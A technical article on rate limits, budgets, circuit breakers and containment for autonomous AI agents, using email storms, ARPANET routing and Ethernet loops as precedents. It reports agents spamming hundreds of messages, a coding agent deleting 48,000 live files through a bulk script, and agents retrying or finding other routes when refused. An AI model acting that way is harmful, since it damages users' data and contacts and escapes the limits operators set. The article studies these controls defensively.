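# Rate limits and blast radius containment for autonomous AI agents

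## What rate limits and containment are meant to bound

Rate limits and blast radius containment limit the damage that autonomous AI agents can do when they make errors. A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent can take in a given period. Containment restricts what a faulty agent can reach. Agents now send messages, spend money, change databases and start other agents without a person approving each step, so one mistake can repeat hundreds of times before anyone looks. Engineers faced much the same problem earlier in email, computer networks, telephone exchanges and automated trading, so their solutions are the obvious place to look for controls.

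In January 2026 Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up an open-source personal assistant called OpenClaw to send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts too. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) gives no cause for the repetition. The harm came mainly from the number of messages, and a cap of ten a day would have stopped most of them whatever the cause.

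### Agents, actions and the controls on them

Here, an *agent* is an AI model that takes actions through software tools towards a goal, with little or no approval of individual steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, adds two features that matter for limits: agents work on objectives that nobody has fully specified, and some can start ("spawn") sub-agents. An *action* is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, buying a server or deleting a record, so reading a file does not count.

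*Fan-out* is the number of recipients, systems or further agents that one action reaches directly. A message to a mailing list of 200 people has a fan-out of 200. High fan-out is often deliberate. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) lists it as a standard design, in which a coordinator splits a task among several worker agents, runs them in parallel and gathers the results.

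Besides the rate limit, two other caps are common. A *budget* limits the total actions, money or harm allowed to a task, however slowly the task uses it up. A *circuit breaker* halts activity when a measured signal crosses a threshold, until somebody resets it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines running software under common control), combines all three. Every agent and every session has a budget for tool calls, computing and spending, plus a cap on changes per time window. The breaker halts the agent and a human takes over when the agent has repeatedly failed to repair the same object, when the system has repeatedly refused its requests, or when a change does not improve the signal that prompted it.

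The *blast radius* is everything that one faulty agent or action can damage, directly or through others. Containment limits it, either by design beforehand or by cutting connections after an alert. Huang and Zhou describe containment by design as nested layers, with a sandbox around the running program, then restrictions on files, network access, request rate and finally spending. Each layer makes the agent somewhat less useful, and they see the central challenge as finding the tightest restrictions under which it can still do its job.

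That leaves *stop time*, the time from the first harmful action to the last. It includes the time someone needs to notice the harm, work out which agent is responsible and decide to stop it, plus the time the stop takes to affect work already under way.

### When one action sets off others

Boyd's assistant repeated itself. It is worse when an action triggers further actions, as when one agent's message prompts three other agents to reply. The quantity to watch is the *amplification ratio*, m, which is the average number of further actions that one action triggers.

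Mathematicians call this a branching process. Start with one action. It sets off m more on average, those set off m² between them, the next round has m³, and so on. If m is below 1 the rounds shrink, and the total comes to

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

If each action triggers an average of 0.5 further actions (m = 0.5), one action leads to an average of 2 actions in all, counting itself. At m = 0.9 it leads to 10, and at 0.99 to 100. A system at 0.9 can look fine because every disturbance still dies away, but a modest change, such as a longer mailing list or a model that sends slightly more messages, can raise m to 0.99 and make the average disturbance ten times larger.

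When m is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value. With m at 1.1, the fiftieth round averages about 117 actions and the running total is near 1,300. Such a cascade can still end by chance, since the first few actions may trigger nothing. It ends reliably only when it runs out of something it needs, such as money, disk space or people to message, or when something outside the process cuts it off.

A retry loop is the simplest case of m equal to 1. When a tool call fails for a permanent reason, each failure triggers exactly one more attempt, indefinitely. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected reports of agents that overran their budgets from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of 110 entries. That ranking is tentative because two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately on the groupings.

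With many agents, m, the average number of further actions each action triggers, is roughly the fan-out multiplied by the chance that each recipient reacts, if a reaction is one further action. If a message reaches 50 agents and each has a 3% chance of replying to all the others, m is 1.5 and the exchange tends to grow. Capping the fan-out at 20 lowers m to 0.6 without changing the agents, and a message then leads to an average of 2.5 messages in all, including itself. A cap on fan-out therefore deserves separate treatment from a cap on speed, because it can turn a growing cascade into one that dies out by itself.

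The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical cascade in which a small coordination flaw leads agents to replan repeatedly and hand each other ambiguous subtasks. Tool calls and messages mount until the system runs short of resources. The agencies don't estimate m, and it need not stay constant, because the overloaded agents in the scenario begin to produce false outputs, which other agents then accept and act on.

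### The token bucket and the damage bound

The usual way to build a rate limit is the token bucket. It is a counter with a maximum, b, and it works like this:

1. The bucket starts full, with b tokens in it.
2. New tokens arrive at a steady rate, r. If the bucket is already full, they are lost.
3. Each action uses up one token.
4. If the bucket is empty, the action does not go ahead.

With a burst size b of 20 actions and a refill rate r of 30 a minute, an agent that has been idle can take 20 actions at once, and then one every two seconds. The limit allows bursts because legitimate work happens at an uneven pace.

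In step 4, the limiter can either refuse the surplus action or queue it until a token arrives. Queuing is often less disruptive for network traffic, but it is a poor choice for a malfunctioning agent because the queue preserves the bad actions and releases them later, possibly after the operator believes the agent has stopped. Refusal also has a drawback, since the agent receives an error and may retry or look for another route.

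Now suppose something goes wrong and it takes a time T to stop it. The bucket held at most b tokens at the start, and rT more arrived in the meantime, so the agent took at most b + rT actions. If h is the worst harm that any single action can do, the total damage D cannot exceed

D = h × (b + rT).

With the figures above, a stop time of 10 minutes allows 20 + 300 = 320 actions, and a stop time of 150 minutes allows 20 + 4,500 = 4,520. The burst is less than 1% of the total in the longer case. Stop time has the largest effect in this example. Even with the rate halved to 15 actions a minute, a 150-minute stop allows 2,270 actions, about seven times as many as the full rate with a 10-minute stop.

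The amplification ratio does not appear in the formula. If every action in a cascade must draw on the same bucket, only r actions get through each minute, so growth that would have been exponential becomes linear. The limit only delays harm, and an agent that nobody monitors will still do the same damage eventually. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for applications built on language models, includes rate limits among the measures that do not prevent harmful actions but reduce how many happen before monitoring detects them.

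Circuit breakers shorten T by making the first response automatic. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes them for whole markets of interacting agents. They would first slow down or charge more to a few unusually fast agents, then pause all non-essential activity if that is not enough. The triggers would include a rapid rise in transactions between agents. Because these breakers depend on such signals, they will not trip on harmful actions that look like normal business.

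A budget limits the damage when T is very long. If a task may send at most 200 messages, the damage stops at 200 messages whether someone notices in ten minutes or in a month. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, treats budgets as more than cost control because they set a mechanical point at which the agent has to stop, hand over to a person or undo its work. A budget for computing is slightly less strict. A model call's consumption is known only when the call returns, so, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) acknowledges, one large call can still exceed the cap before the budget blocks further calls.

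### Where the bound fails

The formula is useless when h is very large. In September 2026, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described an agent that was repairing software for analysing stock-options data. While rebuilding a testing environment, the agent came across Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, treated them as ordinary folders, and followed them into the live files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, gives the developer's count as 48,218 files in 103 seconds and says the agent deleted them with a clean-up script it had written itself.

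A bucket that counted commands would have counted that script as one token. A bucket that counted file deletions, with the same b of 20 and r of 30 a minute, would have allowed about 71 deletions in those 103 seconds. The unit therefore matters as much as the rate, and the agent can change how much a unit contains by writing a program that does the work in bulk. Where no sensible unit exists, the remedy is to reduce h itself by removing the dangerous action. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an agent needs a person's approval to delete anything even in a development system, and cannot delete anything in production.

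The bound also grows with the number of agents. If each of 50 agents has its own bucket, the 10-minute figure rises from 320 actions to 16,000, and the 150-minute figure from 4,520 to 226,000. Many of the fifty may go wrong at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents built on similar models share weaknesses, and the same input can make them all fail. This is *correlated failure*, the failure of many parts at once because they share software, a model or an input. If agents can also start other agents, each with a fresh bucket, the number of buckets may grow exponentially and the total has no bound.

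Agents can be made to draw on a shared damage budget. *Bounded Agents* (2026) works this out for chains of delegation. Every resource has a score between 0 and 1 for the damage it could lead to, and an agent can access a resource only if it has permission and the score fits within the remaining budget. A sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used. If the ceiling is 1 and the parent has used 0.6, the sub-agent cannot access a database scored at 0.5. A sub-agent's maximum blast radius is therefore never larger than its parent's, and an attacker who takes over an agent deep in the chain gets only what remains at that depth. The guarantee depends on accurate scores. It also applies only along a chain, so ten sub-agents working in parallel could each use the same remainder unless they share one running total.

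Agents that share a ledger can exceed their cap when two of them check the balance at the same moment, both find enough for one more call, and both make the call. Khan reproduced this in ordinary Python code, and the agents exceeded their cap in all 30 runs. When a lock on the counter let only one agent at a time check and spend, they did not exceed it in any run.

### Capacity, cost and harm

Much confusion about limits arises because the word covers three aims, and a limit that serves one may do nothing for the others.

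The oldest aim of rate limits is to protect a server's capacity. A company that runs a service caps each customer's requests so that no single customer can overload it. Because these caps only need to prevent overload, they are set well above the rate at which a faulty agent might act. A single hijacked computer in a flooding attack can send more than 20 requests a second, forty times the rate in the worked example. An agent that sends 30 wrong messages a minute for two and a half hours does not strain a mail server.

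Most of the budgets that developers now put on agents are meant to limit cost, which is naturally measured in money or computing. The sums so far are more painful for individuals than for firms. The largest loss in Khan's catalogue, reported by a single user, is about $2,150. But cost is a bad proxy for damage, because an agent may spend a fraction of a cent deleting a database.

To limit harm to others, an operator has to count the actions that cause it, such as contacting people, deleting records or making payments, and these differ between deployments. In Boyd's case, the load on Apple's servers was negligible, and a spending cap high enough to allow the morning news digest might never have been triggered by the messages. A limit on messages to other people would have helped, with a separate, much lower limit for people he had not asked the agent to contact.

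## The Bedlam mail storm of 1997 and limits on reply-all

On 14 October 1997 a Microsoft employee noticed that they were on an unfamiliar mailing list, "Bedlam DL3", and wrote to the list asking to be removed. Other members replied "Me too!" to the whole list, and a few people then wrote to the whole list asking everyone to stop using reply-all. About 15 million messages went through the company's mail system in roughly an hour, and engineers worked for two days to get it back to normal. *Me Too!* (2004), a post by Microsoft engineer Larry Osterman, describes the incident on the blog of the team behind Exchange, the company's mail server software.

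A developer in the internal IT department had created the list while building a tool for writing to employees. It was one of several lists that each held about a quarter of the company's mailboxes. Every message was an ordinary email that its sender had permission to send, and none was part of an attack. Boyd's assistant likewise had permission to send each of its 500 texts.

### Osterman's estimate

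The total is a rough calculation from round assumptions. Osterman supposes that 1,000 of the 13,000 members replied to all. Each reply went to 13,000 mailboxes, so

1,000 × 13,000 = 13,000,000 messages.

Some of the repliers had set their mail program to request receipts, which are automatic notices that a message has arrived or that somebody has opened it. If 200 of them had done so, each got a receipt from every member of the list:

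200 × 13,000 = 2,600,000 messages.

Receipts added a fifth to the load, bringing the total to 15.6 million messages. They could not keep the storm going, because each receipt went to one person and needed no answer. Each reply-all, however, reached 13,000 people, any of whom could respond.

The account gives the size of the list as 13,000 in most places but 25,000 in one. Microsoft had well over 100,000 mailboxes by 2004, and a quarter of that is about 25,000, so the larger number may reflect the year of writing rather than the year of the storm. With 25,000 members, the same assumptions give 30 million messages. Osterman's traffic figure of 195 gigabytes, which later accounts repeat, also contains an arithmetic error, because he takes a tenth of 13,000 to be 130 instead of 1,300. His calculations are still a good guide to how a storm multiplies, but not to the exact size of this one.

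### One reply in 13,000

Polite requests to stop had little chance of working because the list was so large. The amplification ratio, m, is the number of people on the list, n, times the chance p that each of them replies to all. On a list of 13,000, if just one recipient in 13,000 replies, each message leads on average to another, even though the other 12,999 people delete it. If one person in 100 would normally reply, and a stern reminder about email manners cut that by 90%, m would fall from 130 to 13 and the storm would keep growing.

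Storms among people end because p falls over time. Most people complain once, then filter the thread or stop reading it, and the list runs out of members who are willing to reply. An automatic responder won't stop on its own, so it needs a rule that limits its replies.

A small number of replies can cause a very large mail storm if the list is long. On 2 October 2015 an employee of Atos, a European IT services company, emailed a password reset request to a list of 91,053 colleagues. In about an hour the list received 379 messages, or about one for every 240 members, which resulted in 34.5 million deliveries. By Osterman's figures, the Bedlam storm had more than twice as many replies but less than half as many deliveries.

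A cap on recipients lowers n. The last column of the table assumes that one recipient in 5,000 replies to all.

| People one message can reach | Share of recipients who must reply to sustain a storm | m, if 1 in 5,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 91,053 | 1 in 91,053 | 18.2 |
| 13,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 1 in 500 | 0.1 |

With a cap of 1,000 recipients, a message leads to an average of only 1.25 messages in all, but a cap does not prevent every storm. If one recipient in 100 replies, a cap of 500 still allows an average of five replies per message (m = 5), although each reply reaches 500 people instead of 13,000.

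### The crash that repeated its own work

Bedlam also had a second loop, which didn't involve people. Exchange's message transfer agent, the program that moved mail between servers (unrelated to AI agents), had a bug that made it crash on messages with more than 8,000 recipients, but only after it had processed the first 8,000. So 8,000 members of the list got the message and 5,000 did not.

When the program restarted, the message was still in its queue, with no record that anyone had received it. The program started again from the beginning, delivered to the same 8,000 people, and crashed. Five restarts would have produced 40,000 duplicate deliveries of a single reply, while the other 5,000 members would still have received nothing. This is the kind of retry loop Khan found so often among agents, with m equal to 1, except that each failed attempt made 8,000 real deliveries before it failed.

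According to Osterman, switching the program off only deferred the problem, because messages kept piling up and would have started to flow as soon as it came back. The engineers fixed the bug first and then tried to clear the queues. That helped a lot, but millions of copies were still moving around the system. Most of the time it took to stop the storm therefore came after the first burst of replies and was spent on messages the system had already accepted.

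The underlying mistake was to record progress for each message when the effects happened separately for each recipient. A program that retries unfinished work needs a record of which parts it has completed. The usual fix is to mark each recipient as done after delivery and, after a restart, resume from the first unmarked one. A crash between the delivery and the mark still sends one person a duplicate, and if the program marks first, one person may get nothing. Either way, the error affects one recipient per crash instead of 8,000.

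A cap on attempts would have broken the loop even before anyone understood the bug. For example, after three crashes on the same message, the server would have set it aside for a person to look at and moved on to the next.

Agents will face the same problem whenever a task has many outside effects. Suppose an agent is paying 200 invoices and fails at the 120th. If the log records only that the task failed, retrying the whole task pays the first 119 invoices twice. A rate limit would only space out the duplicate payments. To prevent them, the agent needs a record of each payment, or a unique reference on each one so that the bank can recognise and ignore a repeat.

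### The recipient cap and what it counts

After the storm, Microsoft gave Exchange a site-wide limit on the number of recipients in a single message, which Osterman thought would prevent a repeat. Exchange still has this limit, and Microsoft's reference page for the setting, *Set-TransportConfig*, lists a default of 500 recipients for organisations that run their own Exchange servers and 1,000 for Exchange Online, the hosted service.

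However, according to the same page, Exchange counts an unexpanded distribution group, meaning a mailing list that the server has not yet replaced with its members' addresses, as one recipient. When an administrator asked under Microsoft's *Customizable Tenant-level Recipient Limits* (2020) whether a list of more than 1,000 people could get round the limit, the company confirmed that a group in the shared address book counts as one recipient. According to Microsoft's *Exchange Online limits*, a group can have 100,000 members. A message to a single group can therefore reach 100,000 people under a limit that blocks a message to 1,001 individually listed addresses.

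That makes sense if the limit is mainly meant to stop spam from hijacked accounts, as Microsoft now presents it. But it counts the wrong thing to prevent another Bedlam, much as a limit on commands would have counted the script that deleted 48,000 files as one command. For very large groups, Microsoft instead relies on requiring a list of permitted senders or a moderator, which reduces the number of people who can trigger the fan-out but not its size.

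A sender may also have no idea how large the fan-out is. On 14 November 2016 an IT consultant for the National Health Service in Croydon, south London, wrote to a list that she believed had fewer than 20 people on it. A configuration error had put every NHSmail account in England on the list, about 840,000 of them. People who replied to all thought they were writing to a small group too. Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017), which drew on an internal report by NHS Digital, put the result at 500 million emails in 75 minutes, on a system that normally carried three to five million a day. It would take only about 600 messages to 840,000 accounts to reach that total. (The lower figure of 186 million that still circulates comes from a Twitter post, which Silicon UK quoted, multiplying roughly 151 emails by 1.2 million staff.)

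The contract for the mail system required a limit on how much email a user could send at once, but the contractor, Accenture, had not yet delivered it. Once NHS Digital noticed the spike, it disabled reply-all across the service and deleted the list. The servers never crashed, but the queues that had built up by 09:45 delayed mail for most of the day, so here too the effects continued after the sending stopped. Afterwards, NHSmail stopped users from creating lists of that type.

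Telling users to be careful would not have helped, since they had been careful about the list they thought they were writing to. An agent that sends a message to a group address is in the same position unless it is given the number of recipients.

### Detecting a storm and blocking the thread

For more than twenty years after Bedlam, Exchange could not detect a storm in progress. Microsoft's *Reply All Storm Protection in Exchange Online* (2020) describes the detector the company then built into its hosted service. When ten reply-alls go to more than 5,000 recipients within 60 minutes, the service blocks further replies to that thread for four hours. Anyone who tries to reply gets a bounce message explaining the block.

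This is a circuit breaker that resets on a timer instead of by hand. It rejects the surplus replies rather than queuing them, so no backlog goes out when the four hours end. Staff can still reply to all on every other thread, which NHS staff could not do after their administrators disabled the command everywhere.

On a list of 13,000, the tenth reply would have tripped the detector after 130,000 deliveries, or 1% of the 13 million in Osterman's estimate. On the NHS list, ten replies would have meant 8.4 million deliveries, about two days' normal mail. The detector limits the number of replies, but the damage from each still depends on the size of the list. It would also miss slow exchanges, such as nine replies an hour to 13,000 people, which would produce 2.8 million deliveries a day.

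At first every customer had the same thresholds. Microsoft's *Reply All Storm Protection Customizable Settings* (2021) describes an update that lowered the minimum list size, lengthened the block and let administrators adjust most of the settings.

| Setting | 2020 | Default from 2021 | Range open to administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum recipients | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Minimum reply-alls | 10 | 10 | 2 to 20 |
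| Detection window | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | fixed |
| Length of block | 4 hours | 6 hours | 1 to 24 hours |

The 2021 defaults still seem to be in use. *Mail flow*, part of the Australian Signals Directorate's configuration guide for government agencies, has the protection switched on with a minimum of 2,500 recipients.

Microsoft does not let administrators set the threshold below 1,000 recipients. When one asked for 250 in the comments under Microsoft's *New Reply-all Storm Protection Report, Settings UI, and Alert Policy* (2022), the company replied that its analysis suggested most legitimate conversations take place on lists of 500 people or fewer. At that size, the detector would often mistake a lively discussion for a storm and block it. Microsoft expected that annoyed customers would then switch the feature off or raise the threshold back to about 1,000, leaving small organisations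 no better protected than before. It accepted that organisations with fewer than 1,000 users also have storms, and said it hoped to cover them once it could keep false alarms down.

Microsoft gave no false-alarm rates, so it is hard to judge whether 1,000 recipients is the right threshold, but leaving small lists alone seems sound for email. The detector counts replies and recipients, and a busy discussion can produce the same counts as a storm. Missing a storm on a small list also does little harm, since ten replies to 500 people produce 5,000 messages, which is a nuisance for recipients but a negligible load for a modern server.

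A high threshold is much harder to justify when each message can do real harm. Sending 500 customers ten wrong payment demands each would be a serious incident for most companies, and an operator might accept several false alarms a month to prevent it. An agent's threshold should therefore depend on what the agent is sending, and the number Microsoft chose for office email is a poor guide.

A limit can be cancelled before it takes effect if it would disrupt ordinary work. Microsoft (2024) announced that Exchange Online would restrict each mailbox to 2,000 external recipients in 24 hours, to curb bulk mailing and abuse. In January 2026, three months before enforcement was due, Microsoft (2026) cancelled the plan and promised to address the same problems in ways less disruptive to customers' business. Its other limits on sending rates stayed in place.

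### Automatic replies that answer each other

The simplest mail loop involves two people who are both on holiday. A writes to B and then leaves. B's vacation program replies, A's vacation program replies to that reply, and the exchange continues until a mailbox fills up or one of them returns. Each message triggers one more, so m is exactly 1. If an automatic reply goes to several addresses that also reply automatically, m is above 1, and engineers call the result "sorcerer's apprentice mode".

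The rules against this are older than the storm detector and a good deal cleverer. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, set them out as a proposed internet standard, RFC 3834. The main ones are these:

- An automatic reply should carry a label in its header, "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied". Software should not automatically answer any message whose Auto-Submitted label has a value other than "no".
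- An automatic reply should go to one recipient only.
- A vacation program should not send the same notice to the same person more than once in several days. The recommended default is seven.
- An automatic reply may leave its return address empty, and software must never send an automatic reply to an empty address.

If every program follows the first rule, m for automatic replies is zero and the other rules aren't needed. They matter because some programs won't follow it. A program that doesn't recognize the Auto-Submitted label still can't reply if the return address is empty. If that fails too, the seven-day rule limits each side to one notice a week, and the one-recipient rule keeps the loop from spreading to other people.

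Moore also recommends that a vacation program reply only if its owner's own address appears among the recipients. Mail that reaches somebody only through a list then gets no automatic answer, which removes the obvious way for absent employees to flood the list. Automatic replies should not go to the Reply-To address either, because a person may have set it to a whole list, expecting only people to use it.

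These rules can be strict because nobody needs a second vacation notice. But an agent arranging a delivery date with another company's agent has to answer automatic mail, probably several times a day. It can still label its messages as automatic, but the label can't simply mean "do not answer", so agent platforms have had to make their own rules for preventing loops.

A depth limit is one way to allow some automatic answers without allowing an endless chain. Exchange has one for its plug-ins, small programs that can copy a message or add recipients as it passes through the server. A plug-in that keeps processing its own copies creates a loop in which every message looks new. By default, Exchange lets one plug-in process copies of the same message twice, and all plug-ins together three times, before the server stops the loop. Such a cap works even when m is above 1 because it limits the number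 of rounds, but each round can still be large. With ten copies of every message in each round, three rounds produce 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 copies.

Two years after Moore's rules, Microsoft had a storm in which the first 6 million messages needed no human replies at all. Microsoft's *It’s Bedlam all over again…*, another post by Osterman, describes a list of 2,500 people whose permissions somebody had set wrongly, so that any member could send mail in the list's name. One member did, realised the mistake, and tried to recall the message. In Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, each recipient's own copy handled the recall and reported success or failure to the sender. The sender, as far as Outlook could tell, was the list. So 2,500 copies of Outlook each sent a notice to 2,500 people:

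2,500 × 2,500 = 6,250,000 messages.

The cascade stopped there, because a recall notice does not trigger another recall notice. But the total grows with the square of the list's size, so 5,000 members would have produced 25 million messages. The servers slowed down for several hours under about 36 gigabytes of mail but did not crash, which impressed Osterman after 1997. Members of the list, which dealt with security, added to the traffic by writing to it to speculate about who was testing the company's defences.

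Moore's one-recipient rule would not have helped, because each notice had only one address on it. A commenter on the post suggested that software should never send automated replies to a large list. The response was that a size cutoff is hard to choose and that a mail program may not have access to the list's member count. The mail server can check more easily, because it has to look up all 2,500 members before delivering to them.

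## Messages that circulate without end: the ARPANET in 1980 and a Boston hospital in 2002

Mail storms among people end when people stop replying, but network equipment follows fixed rules, so a message that keeps meeting the conditions for forwarding can circulate until somebody intervenes. On 27 October 1980, three such messages made the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the Internet, unusable for several hours. Rosen (1981) traced the cause in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*. He worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, whose engineers restored the network.

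### Three updates in a ring

The ARPANET's nodes were small computers called IMPs (interface message processors), which passed packets of data from one to the next. To choose good routes, each IMP needed a record of which lines were working throughout the network. Every IMP sent a status update at least once a minute, listing its neighbours and the average delay on the line to each. An IMP that received a new update stored it and sent a copy to all its neighbours, which did the same. An update usually reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second.

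This flooding stops only if an IMP can recognise an update it has already seen. Each update carried a sequence number from 0 to 63, which its source raised by one each time, starting again at 0 after 63. Because the numbers wrap round, the larger of two isn't always the newer. The IMPs treated update n as later than update m if either of these held:

- n is larger than m, by 32 or less;
- n is smaller than m, by more than 32.

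So 5 counts as later than 3, and 2 counts as later than 60. An IMP forwarded an update if it was later than the last one accepted from the same source, and discarded it otherwise.

The rule works if all the updates in circulation from one source have numbers close together. The designers had good reason to expect this. No IMP could issue more than 12 updates a minute, so using all 64 numbers took more than five minutes, and the old updates should have disappeared well before then. On 27 October, however, three updates from IMP 50 were in circulation at once, numbered 8, 40 and 44.

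| Last accepted | Arriving | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 40 is larger, by 32 | accept and forward |
| 40 | 44 | 44 is larger, by 4 | accept and forward |
| 44 | 8 | 8 is smaller, by 36 | accept and forward |

When Rosen's team examined the memory of several IMPs, they found queues of updates numbered 8, 40, 44, 8, 40, 44, and so on. Each number counted as later than one of the others, so the IMPs could not settle on a latest update.

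In binary, 8, 40 and 44 are 001000, 101000 and 101100. Dropping one bit from 44 gives 40, and dropping another gives 8. The three updates were otherwise identical, so Rosen concluded that there had been only one, number 44, and that faulty hardware had twice dropped a bit from it. IMP 50 and its neighbour IMP 29 were both malfunctioning that day. A checksum protected each packet in transit, but an IMP that had to resend an update rebuilt it from a table in memory, which had weaker protection. If the update lost a bit there, the IMP sent the corrupted version in a packet that looked valid.

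### Why restarting did not help

The IMPs gave routing updates high priority, so the three updates took up most of their processing time and nearly all their buffers, the memory slots that hold waiting packets. Neighbouring IMPs also exchanged short test messages to check the line between them. IMPs with no free buffers could not receive these messages, so they declared working lines dead. Users then got an error message indicating that no path existed.

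The designers had capped updates at 12 a minute to stop routing from overwhelming the network. IMP 50 never broke that limit, since it was off the network during the outage and issued no updates. The cap applied only to updates that an IMP created, not to those it forwarded. An agent platform would have the same gap if it limited the messages that agents start but not the ones they relay.

The engineers restarted several IMPs in their own building. These worked until they rejoined the network, when their neighbours sent them the bad updates again. A restarted IMP had an empty table, so it would accept any update. Restarting every IMP at the same time would have ended the trouble, because no copy of the bad updates would have survived. But most IMPs were unattended, and the engineers could control them only through the network that had failed.

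Instead they patched the IMPs to ignore all updates from IMP 50, which did no harm because IMP 50 was already down. They worked out how to restore the network in at most an hour. Distributing a patch normally took minutes but could take three or four hours in these conditions, so distribution took up most of the time needed to stop the updates.

To prevent a repeat, Rosen's team changed "32 or less" in the rule to "less than 32". Update 40 then no longer counts as later than update 8, which breaks the ring. Losing two bits one after the other can produce a ring only if one of them is the bit worth 32, so the change prevents every ring that arises this way. Other rings are still possible, such as the one formed by 0, 20 and 40.

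Rosen expected that related problems might appear and wanted a more general defence. Each IMP would detect when a high-priority process was using too many resources, whatever the cause, and put itself into a maintenance mode in which the control centre could reload it. This kind of circuit breaker needs a low rate of false alarms, which an earlier safeguard had lacked. The engineers had already switched off the IMPs' hardware check for dropped bits because most of its alarms were spurious and each one halted the machine.

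### A broadcast on three switches

On the ARPANET, it took a rare hardware fault to keep a message circulating, but on an office network an extra cable can be enough. Most office networks use Ethernet, in which boxes called switches pass packets, known as frames, between the computers plugged into them. Some frames are broadcasts, meant for every computer on the network. A computer might send one to find out which machine has a particular address. A switch copies a broadcast to every port except the one it came in on, and keeps no record of having done so.

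Suppose three switches, A, B and C, are connected in a triangle, so that any one cable can fail without cutting anybody off. NSRC's *Switching Architectures*, a set of training slides for people who run campus networks, follows a single broadcast through such a triangle:

1. A computer on C sends a broadcast, and C copies it to A and B.
2. A copies it to B, and B copies it to A.
3. A and B each send the copy they have just received to C.
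4. C sends the copy from A on to B, and the copy from B on to A.

Two copies now circle the triangle in opposite directions, and nothing removes them. Between switches the amplification ratio m is exactly 1, as with two vacation programs answering each other, but every lap also delivers another copy to every computer on all three switches. Each new broadcast adds two more copies. If the switches forward without delay, each copy is always on one of the three cables, so about three broadcasts are enough to keep every cable busy in both directions.

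Extra cables make the problem far worse because the copies multiply. With four switches, each connected to the other three, a switch sends out two copies for each one it receives, so m is 2. The first round has 3 copies, the second 6 and the twentieth more than 1.5 million. Perlman (2006), in *Routing without tears*, called loops in these networks a disaster because of this exponential growth, and traced the problem to the frame format. Ethernet was designed as a link between neighbours, so its frames have no field for counting the switches they pass through. Engineers later joined many Ethernets together and kept the format.

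### Removing the loop: spanning tree

Radia Perlman invented the usual remedy, the spanning tree protocol. The spare cables stay in place, but the switches stop using as many of them as necessary to remove every loop. In the triangle, with three cables of equal speed, it works as follows.

The switches exchange control messages and choose the one with the lowest identification number, here A, as the root. B and C each find that their shortest path to the root is the direct cable. Only one switch may forward traffic on the cable between B and C. Both are equally far from the root, so B forwards because it has the lower number, and C blocks its port to B. A broadcast from a computer on C now goes to A, then to B, and stops. If the cable from A to C fails, C opens the blocked port and traffic goes through B.

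The weakness is in the rule for opening a blocked port. A switch keeps the port blocked only while control messages keep arriving there. If they stop, the switch treats the other path as broken and, after about 50 seconds with the original protocol's default settings, starts forwarding traffic through the port. This is usually correct, but a faulty cable that carries traffic in only one direction or a switch too busy to process the messages has the same effect. The port then opens even though the other path still works, which creates a loop. The loop adds traffic, and the overloaded switches lose more control messages.

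Routers, which connect separate networks, follow the opposite rule. Perlman pointed out that a router stops using a link when messages are lost. The same choice arises when a supervising program sends agents a regular signal that they may continue. If the signal stops, an agent that also stops may be idle for no reason, but one that carries on will be unsupervised just when the system is overloaded.

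Cisco, the network equipment manufacturer, no longer recommends the original spanning tree protocol for networks in real use. Its guidance, revised in September 2026, is to use routers where practical and a newer version of the protocol elsewhere. Cisco still advises leaving spanning tree on in networks with no spare cables, because somebody may plug one in by mistake.

### Letting old copies expire: hop limits

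Internet packets carry a counter, which Ethernet frames lack. Each router reduces it by one and discards the packet when it reaches zero. Touch and Perlman (2009), in *Transparent Interconnection of Lots of Links (TRILL)*, classed this as a way to mitigate the temporary loops that can form while routers update their routes. A packet that starts with a count of 64 and enters a loop wastes at most 64 transmissions. The counter does not remove the loop, so the next packet to enter it can waste another 64.

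A limit of 64 is low enough because a router normally sends each packet to only one neighbour, so m is at most 1. If each copy produced two more, as with the four switches, 20 rounds would produce about 3.1 million copies. A limit on how deep agents can delegate has the same weakness as Exchange's limit on plug-in loops, so it also needs a cap on fan-out.

Touch and Perlman wanted Ethernets to have similar protection. In the design Perlman had presented in 2006, special switches wrap each frame in an extra header with a hop count, and ordinary computers don't need to change.

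Some equipment still had no such limit in 2018. On 27 December that year, the American telecoms company CenturyLink had a nationwide outage on its fibre network. Nodes received malformed management packets addressed to every node, and each retransmitted them to all its neighbours, including the one that had sent them. The packets looked valid and had no expiration time, so this went on indefinitely, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), quoted in The Register (2019). The outage lasted almost 37 hours, according to the FCC's summary, which Donelan (2019) posted to a mailing list for network operators under the title *FCC: December 27, 2018 CenturyLink Network Outage Report*. At least 886 emergency calls to 911 did not get through.

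### Damping the loop: storm control

Storm control is a rate limit on broadcasts. According to Cisco's *Port-Based Traffic Control*, a switch measures the broadcasts arriving at a port each second. If they exceed a set share of the port's capacity, the switch drops all broadcasts arriving there until the rate falls below that threshold. Traffic addressed to individual machines can continue. Cisco Meraki's older MS switches drop only the excess broadcasts, according to its *How to Configure Storm Control on MS and Catalyst Switches*.

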